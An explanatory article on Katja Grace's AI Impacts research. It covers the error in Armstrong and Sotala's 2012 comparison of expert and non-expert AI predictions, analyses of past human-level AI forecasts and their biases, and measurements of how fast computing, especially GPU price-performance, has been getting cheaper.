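# Katja Grace's work on past AI predictions and the falling cost of computing

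## What did Grace set out to learn, and what did she find wrong in earlier work?

Katja Grace studies when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive and what would follow if it did. In 2014 she and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* page, and she is its lead researcher. Her background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she said the project researches questions about the future of AI and tries to organise what people already know about them.

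Most of AI Impacts' output is web pages that each answer one question. In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace (2022) describes the ideal page as a conclusion at the top with the reasoning below it, often relying on the conclusions of other pages. The pages break large questions into smaller ones that someone can answer, such as whether penicillin caused any sudden change in syphilis trends. Grace wanted to settle what she could with a day's work and a rough calculation, but admits that "we usually fail at this so far". AI Impacts intends its staff to keep revising the pages as disagreements come up. When she announced the site in the post *AI Impacts project*, Grace warned that it covered only a small fraction of the questions readers might have.

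The early work uses two methods to forecast AI. One is to collect what informed people have predicted. The other is to measure how fast computing is getting cheaper, estimate how much computing a human brain does, and work out when that much computing will be affordable. Grace was studying how fast hardware prices were falling when Tucker Davey of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded some of her research, interviewed her for *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (2017). She argued that we should expect AI later if hardware progress slows. She also wanted to know how much hardware contributes compared with better algorithms, a question that forecasts based on hardware alone don't address.

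Both approaches need a definition of human-level AI. The term means AI that can do what a human brain does, about as well, though definitions vary a little. AI Impacts (2014) defines it as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, and distinguishes AI that does this at any cost from AI that does it at the cost of a human. A system that imitated one person for ten billion dollars a year would meet the looser standard but would be too expensive to replace human workers.

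Readers need three more terms to follow the hardware forecasts. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer does arithmetic. Price performance is the speed a dollar buys, for example in FLOPS per dollar. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine that costs a thousand times too much is three orders of magnitude too expensive.

### The 2012 paper

Before Grace studied past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had reached the discouraging conclusion, in *How We're Predicting AI*, that AI experts predict the arrival of human-level AI no differently from anyone else. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had paid for the data under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute.

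Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered that data by searching the literature back to the 1950s. They found 257 predictions, using a broad definition of "prediction". Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), which announced the first results, explains that even the claim "computers can't think because they don't have bodies" counted. Only 95 of the 257 gave a date for human-level AI or could be read as giving one.

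Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single "median" year. Armstrong lists his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2051" would become 2040. If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted only partial AI, or AI far beyond human ability. He didn't adjust those dates, because the list held few of either kind, in about equal numbers.

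Some statements fitted no rule. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint fifteen years out, or an end date thirty years out. Armstrong read extracts and made a judgement, and called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary". He also released a copy of the data without his estimates and urged other people to make their own. The list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by.

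Before showing any numbers, Armstrong and Sotala argued that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting AI. They cited psychological research, by James Shanteau among others, which finds that the quality of expert judgement depends heavily on the task. Experts tend to do well where the task repeats, where they can break it into parts, and above all where they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts human-level AI for 2040 may wait decades and will never get to practise on a second case. Armstrong and Sotala allowed that an expert could do better by building a model and checking parts of it against data, but they found that surprisingly many had not done so.

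They also criticized forecasts based on hardware, which they nicknamed "Moore's law hence AI", after the long-running exponential growth in what a computer chip can hold. People who make such forecasts expect AI to arrive once computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. The paper distinguishes grind, which is progress that follows from enough work and money, from insight, which is progress that depends on a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, unlike insight. The paper's example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then unproved. Forecasters who rely on hardware treat AI as a matter of grind, and the authors thought many of them had never defended that step.

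Then came the results. Armstrong and Sotala counted the years between each prediction and the date it gave for AI. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, or 34%. Of 33 labelled "non-expert", 13 did, or 39%. A further graph showed the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and it looked much the same. Expert predictions also disagreed wildly, often by fifty years. The paper concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". (It also tested the idea that people predict AI for just before their own deaths, and rejected it.)

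The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. The groups of 62 and 33 add up to all 95 predictions, so the 15 failed ones must already be included in the two groups they resemble, and 15 is a small number from which to judge the shape of a distribution. Experts and non-experts also differed slightly, as Armstrong had noticed in *AI timeline predictions* that non-experts were relatively more likely to put AI over 75 years away.

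Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) nonetheless repeated the finding two years later in a journal article, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They added that, leaving out dates beyond 2100, expert predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, against 27 for non-experts. This adds little support for the finding, because two groups can be equally spread out and still centre on dates decades apart.

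### The misread column

AI Impacts had made its own edited version of the data, and Grace knew the spreadsheet well. On 17 May 2016 she published a correction, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), in which she explained that the public spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts.

The dataset had a column called "expert authority", which somebody had apparently misread as a list of experts. It was one of eight columns that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. Others included "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument". From the comments in the data, Grace worked out that the label covered both experts who gave a date on intuition, without further justification, and non-experts who relied on what experts had said.

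That reading classified an AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert, and it could classify a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion as an expert.

Grace had three reasons for thinking this had happened. No other column could plausibly have been used. The 62 predictions labeled "expert authority" and the 33 others exactly matched the sizes of the two groups in the paper. And Sotala, who had done the coding, suggested the same explanation. Both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error.

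The spreadsheet also included several predictions from some of the same people, and five of them were listed as both experts and non-experts: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Grace remarked that it is less surprising that experts and non-experts agree "when they are literally the same people!" These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they could not account for the whole result. But she found other entries that looked wrong if "expert" means someone who works in AI. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work in AI, were listed as non-experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were listed as experts.

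By Grace's rough count, about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons, though she had not checked everyone's credentials. The labels still matched real expertise to some degree. But swapping members between two groups makes them look more alike than they really are, so this kind of mistake favours the conclusion the paper reached.

When a reader asked Grace how she had caught the error, she did not remember well. Her best guess was that she had wanted to see the comparison without the entries AI Impacts had removed, looked for a column marking the experts, and could not find one.

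Sotala, in a reply also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributed the mistake to miscommunication between him and his co-author about how he had coded the data. He was embarrassed by the error but proud that they had published the data, which had let Grace find it. There had been a similar slip in 2012, when a comment under *AI timeline predictions* corrected the belief that the database lacked the predictors' ages. The ages were in a file Armstrong was not looking at.

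### What is left of the finding

Grace did not redo the comparison with people sorted correctly. She thought it looked straightforward and had delayed the post in the hope of doing it, but decided to warn readers sooner. She published a partial substitute from Armstrong, which uses AI Impacts' four groups of predictors: AGI researchers, who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence; other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else.

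| Group | AI predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | AI predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded from this that AGI researchers are optimistic, much like futurists, and that the "others" are pessimistic. He thought every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. He also called the data "incredibly sparse", and the small group sizes support this. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which also reproduce the bottom row and are close to the sizes calculated from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If those sizes are right, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction. A gap at least as large as the one between the two kinds of researcher, 7 of 13 against 6 of 22, would occur by chance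 about one time in nine.

We can use the same counts to make a rough version of the comparison nobody made. Among the two kinds of researcher combined, 13 of 35 (37%) predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 8 of 23 (35%) among futurists and others. So the original claim may be about right for that range of dates, even though the evidence offered for it was no good. The groups differ a little at the far end, where 17% of researchers and 30% of the rest predicted AI more than 75 years ahead. The 2012 paper's broader claim that "no category of predictors stands out from the crowd" holds up worst, because pooling all the researchers hides what may be a real difference between those who work on general AI and those who do not.

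Sotala objected when some readers took the correction to mean that AI experts are good at predicting AI. He pointed out that experts still disagree widely, that many past predictions have failed, and that the psychology of expertise gives reasons to expect poor performance. None of this evidence depends on the misread column, and he is right that it makes up most of the paper's argument. But it supports a narrower conclusion, because wide disagreement shows that many experts must be wrong, and experts as a group could still do better than outsiders.

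Grace noticed that the paper had also shown, by accident, that predictions resting on "expert authority" look much like the rest. She doubted this meant much, because whether a person gives reasons on a particular occasion is probably close to random. Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly changes when he mentions hardware trends.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, still quote the "indistinguishable" finding as evidence about the record of AI forecasts and do not mention the error. Their main point there, that nobody can score forecasts of an event that has not yet happened, does not depend on that finding.

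## What do past predictions of human-level AI show?

A year before Grace found the misread column, AI Impacts had already published its own edited version of the data. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) thanked MIRI for the collection and announced a page about it. By early June 2015, AI Impacts had added several shorter pages on how much weight AI predictions deserve.

AI Impacts started with Armstrong's 95 dated predictions and ended with 65. It deleted survey summaries that the original list had counted as single predictions, because a survey median is a different kind of thing from one person's public claim. It also deleted duplicates from different sources, repeat predictions the same person had made less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. AI Impacts added a few predictions the list had missed, so it must have cut more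 than 30.

Some entries were removed because of how the original collectors had found them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The original list recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also included several estimates of exactly 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The list included only the first answer, so the figure of 70 came from the question and was weak evidence of what the group believed.

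The editing made little difference to the typical date. The average of Armstrong's "median" years rose from 2040 to 2046, and the middle value stayed at 2030. AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's comparisons on the new data, partly because many depended on judging by eye whether two graphs looked different.

The 65 statements are a small part of a database in which AI Impacts (2015) counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI. Of these, 888 came from the Klein survey, an informal online poll that AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) describes as "a guy with a blog polls his readers". Nine other surveys supplied roughly 350 more. An average of all 1,300 would therefore mostly reflect the opinions of one blog's readers.

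### From statements to dates

People usually make predictions such as "human-level AI will come in about 2045" or "it won't be here by 2080", and rarely name the year when they think it becomes more likely than not. AI Impacts converted each statement into one or both of two dates. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which the statement implies human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which the statement implies it is still less likely than not.

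| Statement | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | none | 2080 |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 3000 | none |

AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong's rule of taking the midpoint of a range can assign different dates to two people who mean much the same thing. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" gets a date 100 years away, while someone who expects it "within about 100 years" may get a date only 50 years away, even though both get the same minPY.

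The minPY tends to be too late. Suppose an interviewer asks someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 whether it will exist in 2060. She says yes, and her minPY becomes 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats its graph of minPY dates as an upper limit on when people expect AI. The maxIY tends to be too early, since someone who says AI will not exist by 2050 may not expect it before 2200.

Across the dataset, the median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. If the same people had supplied both dates, their typical real expectation would lie between the two. This is not exact, because some statements give only one date, but the four-year gap suggests that the choice of measure has little effect on the median. The means are less helpful because a few people named very distant dates, which raised both means to 2067.

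### Does the date keep receding?

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that human-level AI always seems to be the same number of years away. AI Impacts tested this by comparing the year of each prediction with the number of years from then to its minPY, and found a correlation of 0.13. If forecasters had all predicted the same date, say 2040, the correlation would be strongly negative, because later forecasters would have been closer to that date. A correlation near zero means that the predicted date has moved later by about one year for each year that has passed.

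In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts took this as weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from new developments. The data could not have shown much learning anyway, because most of the predictions fell within twenty years of one another.

The samples are also small. AI Impacts divided the predictions at the year 2000 and compared the share in each group that expected AI within any given number of years. The shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points. But the group sizes it reports add up to only 18 earlier predictions and 41 later ones. With samples this small, the gap would have to be nearly 40 points to be statistically significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for comparing two distributions.

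Six predictions from before 1980 do stand out, because all six gave a wait shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability that all six would fall below it would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. This calculation is fair only if AI Impacts chose 1980 as the cutoff before looking at the graph, but elsewhere it used 2000 to separate early predictions from late ones.

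Six bold statements are also weak evidence of what most researchers believed at the time. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) includes the Michie survey, a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or close to AI. Fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median estimate was 50 years away, longer than in similar surveys from around 2010.

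### Who expects AI soonest?

AI Impacts had assigned people to its four groups by their apparent research and activities. These are the results for statements made since 2000.

| Group | Predictions | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

At the median, AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, and at least 60 between the least optimistic.

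For almost any date this century, the share of AGI researchers who predicted AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher than in the other group. In groups of 13 and 16, that is about three people. The gap's consistency across dates is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the figures for every date come from the same 29 predictions. AI Impacts also had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier. The predictions span at least 12 years, and if people tend to expect AI a fixed number of years ahead, a group that made its predictions five years earlier will name dates about five years sooner.

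The figures for the two smallest groups are even less reliable. AI Impacts gives the futurists' median as 2030 on one page and 2031 on another, a negligible difference, but it gives the median for "others" as 2101 in one table and 2062 in the next, with no explanation. The median of six predictions depends on the middle two, so reclassifying one person could move it by decades. A survey by the Future of Humanity Institute also provided some evidence against a large divide between insiders and outsiders. People in computer science and people elsewhere in academia gave fairly similar answers, although AI Impacts had not studied those results closely.

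### Do people who speak up expect AI sooner?

People often choose to make public statements because they have something surprising to say, whereas survey participants only have to answer a question, usually anonymously and with little effort. If the people who make public predictions are unusually optimistic, surveys of similar people should produce later dates for human-level AI.

AI Impacts made seven such comparisons. In three, the survey date was later than the date from the matching statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and in one it was two years earlier. The other three surveys drew on mixed groups, and their medians fell within the range suggested by the statements. AI Impacts concluded that survey dates are roughly a decade later than those from statements. It called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous", but still thought it was better than Armstrong and Sotala's, which compared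 mostly recent statements with a single survey from the early 1970s.

The roughly ten-year gap between surveys and statements depends heavily on one comparison. The four surveys with a single matching date differ from the statements by +11, −2, +7 and +23 years, an average of just under ten. The 23 comes from the Bainbridge survey, in which 26 technology experts gave a median of 2085, against 2062 for the "others" in the dataset. Using AI Impacts' other figure for that group, 2101, puts the survey 16 years earlier than the statements and reduces the average of the four to zero.

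Two of the four comparisons use interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel, which AI Impacts counted both as a survey and as statements, so some of the data is compared with itself. But the surveys often asked for the year people expected AI, and a minPY is often later than that. Correcting for this would make the statements earlier and the gap larger. Surveys may well give later dates, but we can't tell by how much from these seven comparisons.

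### Is it wishful thinking?

Some people suspect that AI forecasters expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive around the end of their own lives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it partly to the researcher Pattie Maes. She reportedly collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

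If everyone predicted AI for their seventieth birthday, a 30-year-old would expect to wait forty years and a 60-year-old only ten, so age and waiting time would be almost perfectly negatively correlated. In the MIRI dataset the correlation is −0.017, which is close to zero. Armstrong and Sotala had reached the same conclusion using a different method on the earlier version of the data. This rules out the strict form of the law, but not the weaker claim that many people like to predict AI within their lifetimes.

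AI Impacts suggested that the law might still hold for mind copying, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save someone from death. As another check on wishful thinking, it proposed testing whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

### How large are the biases?

AI Impacts thought two other biases were more serious. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on general AI. Experts will therefore tend to predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they knew as much about AI.

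This bias distorts the overall picture because researchers make most of the predictions. They made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement. Forecasters who followed a fixed procedure that others could check would be less exposed to the bias, but AI Impacts thought few did.

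The other bias comes from which predictions people publish. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. Even careful collectors can miss the later dates. AI Impacts imagined ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may have no reason to. People also like to say surprising things, which can favor very distant dates as well as very near ones.

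AI Impacts judged the publication bias to be less than a decade, based on the comparison with surveys. It used the gaps between groups as a likely maximum for selection bias. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else.

The bias could be larger than that maximum. AI Impacts accepted that expertise could move forecasts in either direction. Suppose that working on AI teaches people how hard it is and pushes their dates back by twenty years, while selection brings them forward by forty. The gap between the groups would then be twenty years, but the bias would be forty. AGI researchers might also expect AI sooner because they know more about it, and there might be no bias at all. We cannot tell which group is right from the difference between them, and AI Impacts said that expertise was hard to exclude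 as an explanation.

AI Impacts thought AI predictions were less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative". It expected surveys, and predictions by people further from AGI research, to be more accurate. Individual predictions must often be wrong by decades, because they are spread over about a century, but a set of forecasts can be useful even when most of them are wrong. Some of the disagreement comes from people predicting different things. When Kruel asked about AI "roughly as good as humans", one researcher took it to mean a system that processes information on similar principles, and another preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs.

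### How do the predictions compare with forecasts in 2026?

Grace's later effort went into large surveys of AI researchers, including one of 2,778 people that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. These dates depend partly on how analysts fit and combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

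Some current forecasts are close to the old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, assuming that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, said 2047.

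The experts' 50% date of 2050 and 75% date of 2065 both assume that human-level AI will happen, so they leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. If we interpolate between the two dates and include that 20%, the chance reaches one half in about 2057. With or without this adjustment, the panel's date is much closer to the 2051 predicted by AI researchers outside AGI than to the 2033 predicted by AGI researchers. But the predicted wait has shortened, because people who said 2051 in the 2000s were looking forty or fifty years ahead.

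Other people now expect much faster progress. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Insiders and outsiders also still disagree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. AI Impacts' 2015 question applies here too, since AI company staff may know more about AI or may have joined because they were already optimistic.

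Recent results partly support the insiders. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckoned that reading their six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have worked well.

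The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early.

AI Impacts' advice to trust people further from AGI research would suggest the opposite. The company leaders' errors do fit a selection bias towards optimism, but a bias of months rather than the decades AI Impacts had suspected. However, Todd scored short-range forecasts of things like test results and revenue, not forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters who expected slower progress in mathematics could still be right to predict human-level AI for 2050 if other abilities take much longer. Most of them were also right to expect no large effects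 on employment or economic output by now.

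## How fast has computing been getting cheaper?

If computing prices start falling more slowly, a hardware-based AI forecast can move back by decades. Suppose a project needs a computer that costs a thousand times its budget. The computer will be affordable in 12 years if prices fall tenfold every four years, but in 36 years if they fall tenfold every 12. Grace (2017) pointed out that forecasters often assume computing will keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate, and that anyone can check whether it has.

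### The 2015 review

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four attempts to measure how fast computing usually gets cheaper. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus converted each machine's speed into "standard operations" per second, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications. He found that computing per dollar had grown an average of 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% a year, or tenfold every four years, from 1980 onwards.

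In a 2008 report on copying human brains into computers, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured computing per dollar in two ways. The first used MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which counts simple instructions of any kind. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. Growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years.

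Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser (2014) extended an older series and found growth of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years. The last source was a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware at various dates that could reach one gigaFLOPS (GFLOPS), a billion FLOPS. AI Impacts called this table "dubious" because many entries had no citation. Its researchers spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 price and failed. That price was also less than a tenth of the prices they had found.

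| Source | Measure | Years per factor of ten, whole period | Years per factor of ten, recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 5 | 4 (from 1980) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 | no estimate |
| Rieber and Muehlhauser | MIPS | 5.2 | 4 (2000 to 2014) |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 3.9 | 3.2 (from 1997) |

Nordhaus agrees with Rieber and Muehlhauser partly because both analyses relied heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate list of processor prices by John McCallum, and the Wikipedia table cited none of the others. AI Impacts still suspected that all four ultimately drew on similar sources.

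AI Impacts concluded from the recent estimates that computing per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. It said all four sources gave figures of 3.5 to 4 years, although the Wikipedia table gives 3.2 for the years since 1997. The evidence is also limited, because only two of the four sources, the Wikipedia table and Rieber and Muehlhauser's series, had any data after 2002. Growth in Rieber and Muehlhauser's series appeared to drop sharply in its last few years.

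For FLOPS, the four-year figure depends on the table AI Impacts distrusted, though the figure has some indirect support. Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOPS rise roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so if MIPS grew tenfold every four years, FLOPS would grow tenfold every four and a half years. This conversion is only a rough guide, because it turns their long-run MIPS figure into 6.3 years for FLOPS, while they measured 7.7.

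### The 2017 check

Checking whether prices are still on trend is harder than measuring the trend. Computing improved by more than ten orders of magnitude over 75 years, so a data point that is wrong by a factor of ten has little effect on the long-run trend, but an error of that size would hide several years of recent progress.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) concentrates on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. GPUs were designed for drawing images, and AI researchers later adopted them. GPUs were by far the cheapest source of FLOPS. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, updated 2017) puts the best GPUs at about $0.03 per GFLOPS and top supercomputers at about $3. Rented cloud computing cost a hundred to a thousand times more than GPUs. AI Impacts therefore set supercomputers and cloud services aside.

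The first of its two datasets came from Wikipedia's lists of GPUs and similar processors. The speeds were theoretical peaks, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's specifications and real programs seldom reach. The prices were mostly the recommended prices at launch, and AI Impacts left out chips with no listed price. Its researchers judged from the graph that the best-value chips had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which gives the headline figure of "10-16 years" per factor of ten.

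For the second dataset, they used archived copies of the best-value GPU page from Passmark, a website that ranks chips by their speed on its own standard test. Each copy showed prices at the time, so the data included older chips that had become cheaper. The highest scores appeared and disappeared in a way that looked like error, so the researchers tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 chips instead. Performance per dollar on this measure doubled every 3.7 years. A tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings, or 12.3 years at that rate.

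Both results depend on the numerical precision used. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes calculation faster but less precise. AI Impacts counted only single-precision operations, which use 32 bits. At double precision (64 bits), its data showed that prices had not improved in five years and had even got worse. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were trading double-precision speed for single-precision speed, and disregarded the result.

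Grace called the work a "cursed investigation", with conflicting numbers everywhere. AI Impacts explained that when its researchers got an unbelievable result, they would look for the error behind it. It warned that any remaining mistakes were "likely to be biased toward giving results that we find believable". If the researchers expected the old trend to continue, this habit would have tended to hide a slowdown. The price levels are a bigger worry, because in 2015 AI Impacts had put GPUs at about $3 per GFLOPS, up to a hundred times its 2017 figure. It blamed error and noise for most of the difference.

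Progress was steady within both datasets from 2011 to 2017. The slowdown appears only when they are compared with older data, which used other measures. Grace thought the different measures probably did not explain the slowdown, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. Twelve years is three times the four-year trend but only about one and a half times Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years for FLOPS.

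### Did later measurements find the same slowdown?

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, uses 38,138 asking prices from shops and resellers for 352 GPUs. Based on these prices, single-precision computing was getting ten times cheaper every 17 years. Based on launch prices, it was getting ten times cheaper every 12.5 years, which is close to the 2017 result. Bergal found no GPU cheaper than the 2017 figure of $0.03 per GFLOPS, and nobody claimed a $20 reward for finding one.

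Lower precision gave a very different answer. At half precision (16 bits), the price fell tenfold every ten years. For half-precision "fused multiply-adds", it took only about five. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, which is most of what a neural network does, and Nvidia had begun adding special circuits for it called Tensor Cores. Bergal suspected that some of this was catching up, as manufacturers gave more of each chip to half-precision work. (One of the page's checks contains a slip. It equates a fall of 14% a year with a factor of ten in eight years, when it would take about fifteen.)

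*Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster progress in a larger sample. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, single-precision FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every 8.2 years. For the best-value GPU of each month, which is closer to what AI Impacts measured, tenfold growth took 9.8 years. Epoch AI found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends, and objected that Bergal's fast rate for multiply-adds was based on nine data points. But its own 16-bit sample had only 91 GPUs and was consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

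Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, split the data on the same 470 GPUs at 2015. They report changes in base-10 logarithms as percentages, so their "8.1% per year" means 0.081 orders of magnitude per year. At the rates they found, GPU computing got ten times cheaper every 7 years before 2015 and every 12 years afterwards. The later rate is close to AI Impacts' result.

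Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in prices slowed in the mid-2010s but not earlier. Their figures for ordinary processors (CPUs) don't fit this well. On average, prices fell at a rate of tenfold every 5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 11 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 71 years after that. Without one test on which costs rose, the last figure is about 26 years. Coyle and Hampton also chose 2015 partly to space their breakpoints evenly, so they did not derive that date from the data. The four-year pace probably applied to CPUs and ended around 2005, before AI Impacts' GPU data began.

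The newest figures show much faster progress. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which would give a tenfold improvement in 5.8 years (4.5 to 7.5). But performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so three years of data may not give a reliable long-run rate.

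Unlike the 2017 measure, this one covers specialised AI chips, weights them by sales, and multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. Someone who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can thus gain more than 49% a year.

### What a dollar buys on a current AI chip

The cost of computing on Nvidia's GB300 depends heavily on the numerical precision used. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs and publishes speeds for the whole rack. Many of these speeds assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline number. The table below excludes that doubling. It uses a price of $43,000 per GPU, the middle of Epoch AI's estimated range of $38,000 to $49,000.

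| Precision | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOPS) | GFLOPS per dollar | Price per GFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (single) | 83 | 1.9 | 52 cents |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 58 | 1.7 cents |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 116 | 0.9 cents |
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 349 | 0.3 cents |

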